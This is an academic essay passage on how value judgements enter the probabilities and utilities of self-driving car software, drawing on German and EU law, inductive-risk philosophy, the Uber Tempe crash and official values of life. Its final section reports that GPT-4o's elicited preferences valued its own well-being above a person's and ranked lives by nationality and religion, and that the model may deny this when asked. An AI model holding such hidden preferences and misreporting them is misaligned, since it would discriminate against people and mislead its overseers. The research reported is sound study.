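Legislators have written duties of this kind into the law on automated vehicles. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Under the amended act, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming at least one of several legally protected interests, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another,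 it may not weight their lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains a similar ban. It also prohibits a vehicle from putting the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside.

The ban on personal characteristics in effect limits how finely a designer may divide outcomes. Her utilities may not distinguish the death of a child from the death of an old man, even if her own ethical theory would, and even if surveys showed that most people want the car to spare the child. The ban's implications for probabilities are less clear. The same impact is more likely to kill an eighty-year-old than a twenty-year-old, so a car that gave every death equal weight but predicted deaths accurately would tend to steer away from the older person. One could describe this car as weighting only risk,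 or as weighting age indirectly. The same question arises for Goodall's motorcyclist, whom a safety-maximising car would hit because he wears a helmet, if a helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

The German act gives human life priority only in situations where harm to one interest or another is unavoidable, so the priority does not require a car to stay parked. In ordinary driving, the car may accept small risks to life in order to get somewhere. The priority also does not apply to the close pass, because the car could wait. Ordinary traffic rules on passing distance apply instead.

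Within an emergency, however, the difficulty with continuity returns. Suppose a car can either hit a parked lorry, which will certainly wreck both vehicles but hurt no one, or swerve past it with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian. If "highest priority" means a lexical ranking, the car must hit the lorry, even if the chance were one in a billion. If it means a very large but finite weight, the car may swerve when the probability is low enough, but the clause doesn't specify that probability. It also doesn't specify how likely a collision must be before harm counts as unavoidable, which a car needs because it has only estimates. Hölzer quotes with approval Paulo and Kirchmair's advice to legislators that "Regulation needs to talk to code", but an engineer who implements the German rule still has to choose both numbers herself.

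## Value judgements in the probabilities

A defender of the neutrality claim could accept all of this about outcomes and still hold that the probabilities are neutral. How often cyclists swerve is a matter of fact, and a utilitarian and a Kantian who watch the same ten thousand cyclists will count the same number of swerves. On this natural view, values enter a decision model through its outcomes and utilities, while its probabilities come from science.

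The view is right that a designer who lowered the estimated probability of a collision because she wanted the car to arrive sooner would be making a mistake, whatever ethical theory she held. But she must also decide when the evidence is good enough to rely on, and in doing so she may consider how bad it would be to be wrong.

### Inductive risk

The best-known argument for this comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner claims that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want very good evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no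 defects. Philosophers call the chance of going wrong in such a decision "inductive risk". Rudner finds the same judgement in ordinary statistics, where researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of error, and he quotes a textbook's admission that nothing is sacred about these figures.

Wavell, writing in the journal *Zygon*, objects that Rudner's argument covers only hypotheses that people accept for social or medical purposes, not science that aims purely at knowledge. This objection may exempt astronomy, but not the design of a self-driving car, whose software exists to guide action.

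The more serious reply came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) points out that how bad a mistake is depends on how the hypothesis will be used. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't refer to either of them. If the scientist accepts or rejects it once and for all, she will serve one of her clients badly. Jeffrey concludes that she should instead report the probability that the vaccine is safe, and that the physician and the vet should each combine it with their own utilities.

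Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. He seems right that there is no vicious regress here, because a person can be 70 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But an engineer who has to calculate a probability is in a weaker position, because she must assume that the labels in her training data are mostly correct, that next year's roads will resemble last year's, and that her kind of statistical model is good enough. She could give each of these assumptions a probability too, but that would require further assumptions, and at some point she has to stop and release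 the software.

Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. He also admitted that in the best theory then available, Rudolf Carnap's, choosing the function that turns evidence into probabilities was itself a practical decision. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fails, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

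### How near a car comes to Jeffrey's ideal

A car that runs on a POMDP seems to combine the roles of Jeffrey's scientist and physician. It can act on an 80 per cent probability that the object ahead is a cyclist and a 20 per cent probability that it is a pedestrian with a bicycle, without having to accept that it is a cyclist.

Even the car's observations need not be certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* credits Jeffrey with showing how a person can revise probabilities using uncertain evidence. Suppose that cyclists who look over their shoulder swerve 10 per cent of the time and other cyclists swerve 1 per cent of the time. If the car has only a blurred image and assigns a 70 per cent probability that this cyclist looked, it should assign a probability of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 per cent that she will swerve.

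In practice the car falls short of the ideal. It assigns probabilities only to the states its designer listed, so any state she left out has a probability of zero whatever the sensors record. Engineers also simplify the model to make it solvable. An engineer who drops unlikely states to save computing time is treating them as false, and so rejects a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. She has good reason to rule out a plastic bag before an equally unlikely child, because overlooking the child could do more harm.

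Roff points out that a car that learns needs long and varied experience, and may still be confused by something completely new. Somebody therefore has to choose which situations it practises in. Much of that choice is technical, but when the budget is limited, more practice at responding to lorries leaves less for responding to children.

### When to treat an object as a pedestrian

The effect of values is easiest to calculate where the software must sort objects into two classes. Let p be the probability that an object in the road is a pedestrian. If the car brakes hard and nobody is there, it has raised a false alarm, at cost F. If it drives on and somebody is there, it has missed a pedestrian, at cost M. Both costs are measured against the right response, which costs nothing. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and driving on has an expected cost of p × M, so braking is better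 when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the car should brake for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. If the loss from a miss is 999, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Two designers who agree on every fact, including that an object has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, could therefore program their cars differently, one to brake and the other not to.

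Jeffrey would say that this value judgement is in the utilities, where it belongs, and that the 0.5 per cent is as neutral as before. He would be right if the software that plans the car's movements received the 0.5 per cent. But a detector typically gives each object a confidence score, and engineers often discard objects that score below some cut-off. The cut-off then takes the place of F and M inside the perception software, and the engineer who sets it may never have seen the utilities.

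A fixed cut-off also discards information that the planner could use. Jeffrey observed that someone who tries the ice on a lake cannot arrange to fall in only part way, but a car can slow down a little. Suppose that slowing gently carries a loss of 0.1 when nobody is there and halves the harm when somebody is. If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 99, the car should drive on when p, the probability that somebody is there, is below about 0.2 per cent, slow gently when p is between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent, and brake hard above that. The 1 per cent threshold is correct only when the car must choose between driving on and braking hard. A detector that discarded everything below 1 per cent would leave the car driving at full speed towards some objects for which it should have slowed.

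### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how engineers can build such judgements into software without writing down how bad any outcome would be. On the night of 18 March, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

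Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. So for about four seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although her successive positions showed her crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Jeffrey's complaint about accepting hypotheses applies well to this design, because the software settled on one classification at a time and predicted her path from that alone. If it had considered several possible classifications at once and used her earlier positions regardless of the label, it might have predicted the collision sooner.

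The software registered a bicycle directly in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Avoiding a collision would now have required harder braking than the design allowed. In such emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

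False alarms can also hurt people. In the eighteen months before the crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not blame these collisions on false alarms, but they show that when a car brakes without warning, people in that car and in the vehicle behind it may be hurt.

Uber accepted the delay because a person would be watching. If the loss from a miss is 999 and the operator would catch 99 out of every 100 misses, the average loss from a miss by the software is only about 10, and the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. But the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If operators fail to catch 34 per cent of misses, the average loss is about 340 and the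 threshold is only 0.3 per cent. A mistake about how attentive people are can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about the value of a life. The NTSB blamed Uber mainly for mistakes of this kind. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks it should have expected.

Uber later removed the delay, kept each object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that false alarms had not increased. If so, the old design had caused more misses without reducing false alarms, which is worse on any ethical theory. But Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so its statement does not show how many false alarms there would have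 been at the speed of the crash.

### Whom the detectors miss

A single cut-off can also expose some people to more danger than others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of pedestrians missed from 7 to 61 per cent for one detector, ALFNet, and from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN.

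They also found that detectors were more likely to miss people with parallel legs or straight arms, and people seen from the side. The last group worries them most, because someone a car's camera sees from the side is typically crossing in front of the car. Hiding a person's lower body, as a parked car might, reduced detection more than hiding the head.

Earlier studies also found gaps between age groups. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the leading detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors and found that the proportion of children they missed was 20.14 per cent higher than the proportion of adults, with significant differences between men and women at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier findings of lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light. These results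 all come from research detectors working on camera images. A car that also uses radar and laser sensors and tracks people over time may miss far fewer of them.

Unequal detection is partly a defect, since no ethical theory recommends failing to detect children. Sometimes engineers can fix it without making anyone else worse off. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* found conditions in which detectors were both fairer and more accurate. Where better detectors are not available, a designer could lower the cut-off for small figures, but her car would then brake more often for dogs and litter bins. She can measure how many extra false alarms she would get for each extra child detected, but she cannot determine by measurement how many are worth accepting.

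A designer may set a lower cut-off for children only to correct for scores that come out too low. But a designer who valued a child's life more than an adult's, which the German and European rules forbid, would program the same cut-off. A regulator who looked only at the number could not tell which reason was behind it.

### Choosing a comparison group

Estimating a probability can be as hard as deciding what to do with it. In the cyclist example, the close pass gives the cyclist a 4 in ten million risk of serious injury. At $1 million an injury, its expected cost is $0.40, compared with $0.50 for the wide pass. The close pass is therefore best only while the cyclist's risk is below 5 in ten million.

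Suppose the 4 comes from records of all cyclists on two-lane roads. This cyclist is about sixty, and the figure for cyclists over sixty is 6. She also appears to be an experienced rider, and the figure for experienced riders is 3. She belongs to all three groups. The car squeezes past if the designer uses the figure for all cyclists or for experienced riders, but crosses the centre line if the designer uses the figure for cyclists over sixty. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A frequency is always the frequency in some group, and any individual belongs to many groups with different frequencies.

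The narrowest group, experienced cyclists over sixty on this road at this hour, would have too few records to estimate the risk reliably, because serious injuries are rare to begin with. If the true risk were exactly 4 in ten million, a study of ten million close passes would still have about an 11 per cent chance of recording seven or more injuries, and no narrow group will supply anything like that many passes.

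The NTSB found no record of a pedestrian killed or injured on that stretch of road in the ten years before the Tempe crash, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Someone who relied on this local record could have thought the risk to pedestrians negligible. The NTSB instead compared the road with city streets in general, and held that a company testing there should expect people to cross between junctions. It also had local evidence for this, since Uber's own operators reported that they sometimes met pedestrians doing so. Its choice of comparison was surely the better one, but the crash record alone did not determine it.

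Statisticians do not need ethics to check which grouping would have best predicted past injuries, or to combine the broad record with the narrow one, giving the narrow one more weight as it grows. But 4 and 6 may both remain credible after this work. A designer who then enters 4 favours the passenger's time, and one who enters 6 favours the cyclist, whether or not they see it as a moral choice.

### Using a set of probabilities

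She could also refuse to choose a single probability. Jeffrey reported in 1956 that the most influential statisticians of the day thought that in many cases nobody could justify any numerical probability. A designer who agrees can give the car a set of probabilities containing every figure the evidence leaves open. Suppose this set runs from 2 to 7 injuries per ten million close passes, and the other risks stay as they were. The expected cost of a close pass then ranges from $0.20 to $0.70, while the wide pass costs $0.50 and waiting costs $0.55.

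The set reflects how little the designer knows, but it still lets the car rule out waiting, which is worse than the wide pass whichever figure is correct. However, the close pass is best at the low end of the set and the wide pass is best at the high end, so the set alone does not determine which pass the car should choose.

It therefore needs another rule. It could compare the acts by the highest expected cost that the set allows. The close pass could cost $0.70 and the wide pass $0.50, so the car would pass widely. If it compared them by the lowest expected cost, it would pass closely. The designer can also give weight w to the highest cost and 1 − w to the lowest. The close pass then scores $0.20 + $0.50 × w, which is less than the wide pass's $0.50 when w is below 0.6. The accident records provide no evidence on whether w should be 0.5 or 0.7. The weight measures how cautious the car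 should be when it does not know the probabilities, which is separate from how cautious it should be about a gamble with known probabilities.

Jeffrey discussed a close relative of the worst-case rule, the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to make the greatest risk as small as possible. Wald showed that this amounts to playing a game against an intelligent and malevolent Nature. Jeffrey placed it at the pessimistic end of a scale, with a best-case rule at the other end, and objected that both ends assume a Nature that is sensitive to human likes and dislikes. He then softened this objection, saying that a person would sometimes do well to be as cautious as possible, but that we lack an account of when.

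Most people seem to want some caution of this kind. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for black fits both choices. Roff cites the experiment as evidence that people choose inconsistently and that their intuitions would make poor training data for a car. One could equally conclude that people consistently avoid bets with unknown odds, and that a car with a single probability for everything would leave out something they care about.

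Caution of this kind does not always favour the cyclist. The risk of a wide pass is also an estimate, since few cars record how often they narrowly miss oncoming traffic. If the evidence allowed anything from 3 to 9 injuries per ten million wide passes, a wide pass could cost up to $0.90, and the car would wait under the worst-case rule. If the designer were also unsure how often drivers run into the back of a waiting car, the choice could change again. The choice depends on how wide she makes each set, and she has to decide how unlikely a figure must be before she leaves it out. This is Rudner's question about how strong the evidence needs to be, and people who bear different risks may reasonably answer it differently.

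## Where the utilities come from

Even if the designer settles on the single probabilities in the original table, she must still assign numbers to the outcomes before the car can choose. A defender of the neutrality claim might hope to get these numbers from mathematics, because a theorem shows how to turn an agent's preferences into utilities.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

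The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the proof in 1947, in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered an agent that chooses among gambles with known probabilities, and assumed that its preferences meet four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
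- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Independence means, for example, that a car that prefers being late to denting its bumper should also prefer a 10 per cent chance of being late to a 10 per cent chance of a dent, if nothing else differs. Critics reject completeness for options that are hard to compare, and independence because it rules out some kinds of caution. If an agent meets all four axioms, we can give every outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is why two different sets of numbers gave the same answer in the doctor's antibiotics example.

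The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If a car is indifferent between a delay of 108 seconds and a one-in-four-million chance of seriously injuring someone, the delay has a utility of 0.99999975.

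To use this method, however, one must already know what the agent prefers. The theorem provides a way to represent preferences that meet the axioms, but it gives no reason to choose some of those preferences over others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numbers from preferences, whereas the designer of an autonomous car gives it preferences by choosing the numbers.

### One price in the cyclist example

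In the cyclist example, the number that matters most is the cost of a serious injury, which the designer set at $1 million. Call it C. Waiting leads to 1.5 injuries per ten million manoeuvres and costs $0.40 in delay, while a close pass leads to 4 injuries and no delay. The close pass is therefore cheaper when

4 × C / 10,000,000 < 1.5 × C / 10,000,000 + $0.40, that is, when C < $1.6 million

At a price below $1.6 million the car makes the close pass, and at a higher price it waits behind the cyclist. At exactly $1.6 million both acts cost $0.64. The wide pass is never the best choice, because it leads to 5 injuries and so costs more than the close pass at any price.

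Dollars are only a convenient unit here, and the choice depends on how an injury compares with a delay. At $13.30 an hour, $1.6 million equals nearly fourteen years of waiting, and the designer has to decide whether a serious injury is worse than that. She can set the figure herself, use an official one, or try to infer it from people's choices.

### Numbers that designers choose

The Google patent that Goodall reproduces is an example of designers choosing the utilities themselves. Its scale assigns 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 10,000 to being hit from behind in the left lane, 5,000 to being hit by a large truck, 50 to interfering with a planned right turn, 10 to losing the camera's current view and 2 to losing the information from a minor sensor.

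One way to check such numbers is to convert them into money. When Goodall was writing, US officials recommended valuing the prevention of a death at $9.4 million. If hitting the pedestrian would kill her, one point on the scale is worth $94, and interference with a right turn costs $4,700, or about two weeks of one person's time. Hardly anyone would pay that to avoid missing a turn. The figure would be lower if the pedestrian would probably survive, and the patent's numbers are only examples. But each number looks reasonable alone, and the strange trade-off appears only when one compares two of them.

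Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran checks of this kind on published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For nine of the papers, they could compare a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score.

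They then used the continuity axiom to work out the crash rate at which each function ranks driving and staying parked equally. Suppose a function gives 1 for completing a ten-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −9 for crashing halfway. A car that completes nine trips for every crash then scores the same on average as a parked car, so the function ranks driving higher whenever the car covers more than 95 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues compared the real functions with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine ranked driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would.

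These were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, and the results do not show how cars on public roads weigh crashes. A researcher might defend a light penalty because a car penalised too heavily for crashing may learn that never moving is the safest policy. Knox and colleagues answer that she could start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. No ethical theory favours crashing over staying parked. The researchers chose numbers that did not match what they themselves presumably wanted, a problem that can arise even among people who agree completely about ethics.

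The way the researchers chose the numbers may be part of the explanation. Researchers behind eight of the papers described their methods to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the weights or revised the list of things they rewarded until the car drove satisfactorily. Weights tuned this way may fail in situations the researchers didn't test. Many of the functions also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes counts against moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

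Tuning can be more disciplined than this. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, such as by climbing or descending. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic by treating an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process. They gave a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and much smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. They then simulated large numbers of encounters and adjusted the penalties until both the risk of collision and the rate of disruptive alerts were acceptable. The final penalties are therefore settings that produce acceptable behaviour, not measurements of how bad a near collision is compared with an alert. People had to judge what was acceptable before they could find these settings.

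A designer might prefer to ask experts in ethics. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* discusses EthEl, a prototype robot by Michael and Susan Anderson that reminds a patient to take her medicine. The Andersons based it on W. D. Ross's theory, which recognises several basic duties that may conflict. Each act gets three scores from −2 to +2, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. In the paper's illustration, when the medicine is only slightly late, reminding her scores 0, 0 and −1, while leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2, so the robot leaves her alone. Later, when she is in danger, reminding her scores 2, 2 and −1, so the robot reminds her.

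The Andersons took their scores from the judgements of medical ethicists, who agreed unanimously on only 4 of 18 cases, or 8 counting each case's mirror image. A learning program extended the pattern to the rest. The paper defends a form of utilitarianism and argues that any attempt to build ethics into a machine has to put numbers on values, even one based on duties. If that is right, neither a duty-based machine nor one that maximises expected utility is likely to avoid the judgements that the numbers represent, so the difficulty of choosing utilities is no reason to prefer the duty-based machine.

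### Official valuations of life and injury

Governments already assign monetary values to injuries when they decide which roads to improve, and a designer could use their figures. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a unit for a car's rewards. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in 2026, gives $14.2 million as the value of a statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025.

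*Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for its own decisions, defines the value of a statistical life (not any particular person's) as what people would be willing to pay for reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

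Economists commonly estimate these amounts by comparing the wages of safer and more dangerous jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* took a figure of $9.1 million for 2012 from published studies, and the department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes. The department assumes an income elasticity of 1.0, so a 1 per cent rise in real incomes raises the value of a statistical life by 1 per cent.

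For injuries, officials use fractions of this value. The FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the agency that regulates American lorries and buses, takes a share of the statistical-life value based on the injury's severity, then adds medical bills, lost productivity and similar costs. An older government table, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, counts the mildest grade of injury as 0.28 per cent of a death, grade 3 ("serious") as 8.08 per cent, grade 4 ("severe") as 20.08 per cent and the worst survivable grade as 66.82 per cent.

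If we apply these old fractions to the current $14.2 million, a grade 3 injury costs about $1.15 million and a grade 4 injury about $2.85 million. The threshold in the cyclist example, $1.6 million, is between them. A designer who follows the official figures will therefore build a car that squeezes past the cyclist if the typical injury is grade 3, and one that waits if it is grade 4. The $0.40 for the delay is based on an older value of time. If that value has risen by half, as the value of a statistical life has since Goodall wrote, the threshold becomes about $2.4 million, which is still between the two grades. In this case the official figures do determine the design once someone has measured how badly cyclists get hurt, which is what a defender of neutrality would want.

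Yet the figures rest on moral assumptions. They measure the badness of a death by what people would pay to avoid small risks, which depends on how much money people have. Officials reduce the effect of wealth by using one figure for everybody, which is a further moral choice. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice the adult figure. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. A designer who had copied the commission's figures would have had to halve the value of a child's life that day to keep matching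 them.

Goodall also warns against using the figure where someone is almost certain to die. A value of $9.4 million does not mean that one may kill a person by paying that amount, and nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests that the value of a life should increase steeply as the probability of death rises. Many people would agree, but this departs from the rule of maximising expected utility, under which the badness of a death does not depend on how likely it was. The designer would also have to go beyond the official figures, which are meant for small risks to unidentified people.

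### Learning preferences from what people choose

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that designers should stop trying to write down the utilities. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that people care about far more than anyone can list, and that a capable machine with an incomplete objective may sacrifice whatever the objective omits. Russell has used the example of a household robot that is told to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat.

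Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty is important for safety. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. If it is unsure, it can take a person's reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do something she would not want. Inverse reinforcement learning is one method for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

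A car could learn its owner's preferences this way. If she drives herself to work and always waits behind cyclists when the risks are those in the table, she appears to value avoiding a serious injury at more than $1.6 million. If she squeezes past, she appears to value it at less. The car would then act on her preferences without its designer having to judge them.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that choices are an unreliable guide even to what one person wants, because she may be misinformed. Suppose the owner values an injury at $5 million but believes that a close pass has only a 2 in ten million chance of injuring the cyclist, when the true figure is 4. Given her belief, the close pass is better than waiting if she values an injury at less than $8 million, so she squeezes past. A car that assumes she knows the true risk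 will conclude that she values an injury at less than $1.6 million, and will drive more dangerously than she would want if she knew the facts.

People's preferences may also have adapted to their circumstances. A cyclist who has ridden for years on roads where cars brush past her may keep close to the kerb and never complain, and a car that learned from her behaviour could assign little value to giving her more room. A preference can also be morally wrong. If the car's owner squeezes past cyclists because she enjoys frightening them, a car that accurately learns her preferences will frighten them too.

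Russell accepts that people often act against their own preferences, and thinks that machines will have to allow for this by learning how human minds work. This works well when the owner is misinformed, since the car could ask her how dangerous she thinks a close pass is. It works less well for the cyclist who has grown used to danger. To correct for her habits, the car needs to estimate how much room she would want if she had lived with safer roads, which it cannot observe. The malicious owner's behaviour may reveal her preferences accurately, and a designer who excludes them is making a moral judgement that was not learned from the owner.

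*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism. It argues that people build their preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking of outcomes leaves much of this out. Two drivers may both wait behind the cyclist, one because she cares about the cyclist and the other because she fears a fine. A car that learned only from their choices would not distinguish between them, but they would behave differently on an empty road without police. The paper proposes that machines follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. A car would then follow the standards of a good driver instead of its owner's tastes. That seems right for a machine that puts other people at risk, but someone still has to decide what a good driver would do behind the cyclist. Learning from many people would not remove the problem,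 because their preferences conflict and the designer needs a way to combine them.

### Preferences found in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether these models have acquired utilities that nobody deliberately gave them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and presented them in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

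They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a spread of σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

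The larger language models matched this description better. Fewer than 1 per cent of their preferences among three outcomes were circular, and the utilities they gave to gambles were closer to the expected utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

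To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of that number, U(N) = a × ln N + b. On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, which a utilitarian who counts every life equally would reject. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of lives that have equal utility. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist's. Its choices also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

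If these results are right, they show how little the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. A model can come close to having coherent preferences and still rank people's lives by nationality and religion, which hardly any ethical theory would allow. Mazeika and colleagues responded by changing the utilities of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They retrained it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But another language model played the citizens, using six American profiles for each question, and the researchers had to decide that these were the right people to imitate.

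### Whether the results survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the questions after long passages of code. Other researchers have also found that small changes in wording often matter little. In *EconEvals* (2025), which measured how patient six models were about money, the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation and changes to the prompt had no significant effect. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording altered models' decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 per cent and their answers to a questionnaire about values by 9.3 per cent.

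How stable a model's preferences are depends on the model and on what changes in the question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reworded questions about hotel rooms. The prices that Gemini 3.1 Pro was willing to pay stayed fairly steady, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama 3.3 70B's varied so much that some turned negative. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), paraphrasing made little difference, but reordering the multiple-choice options substantially changed what all six models chose.

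A harder test changes the task in which the question arises. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the *Utility Engineering* experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, the most capable being Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made its choices with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

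That factor is large enough to change what the car does. If a model valued a serious injury at $1 million while writing a news article and at $1.9 million while writing a school essay, a car that used the first figure would squeeze past the cyclist and one that used the second would wait. A designer could choose one context, but she would need a reason to think it gives the right value. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking with no stated task is not a neutral baseline either, since it was often among the most unusual of the five contexts.

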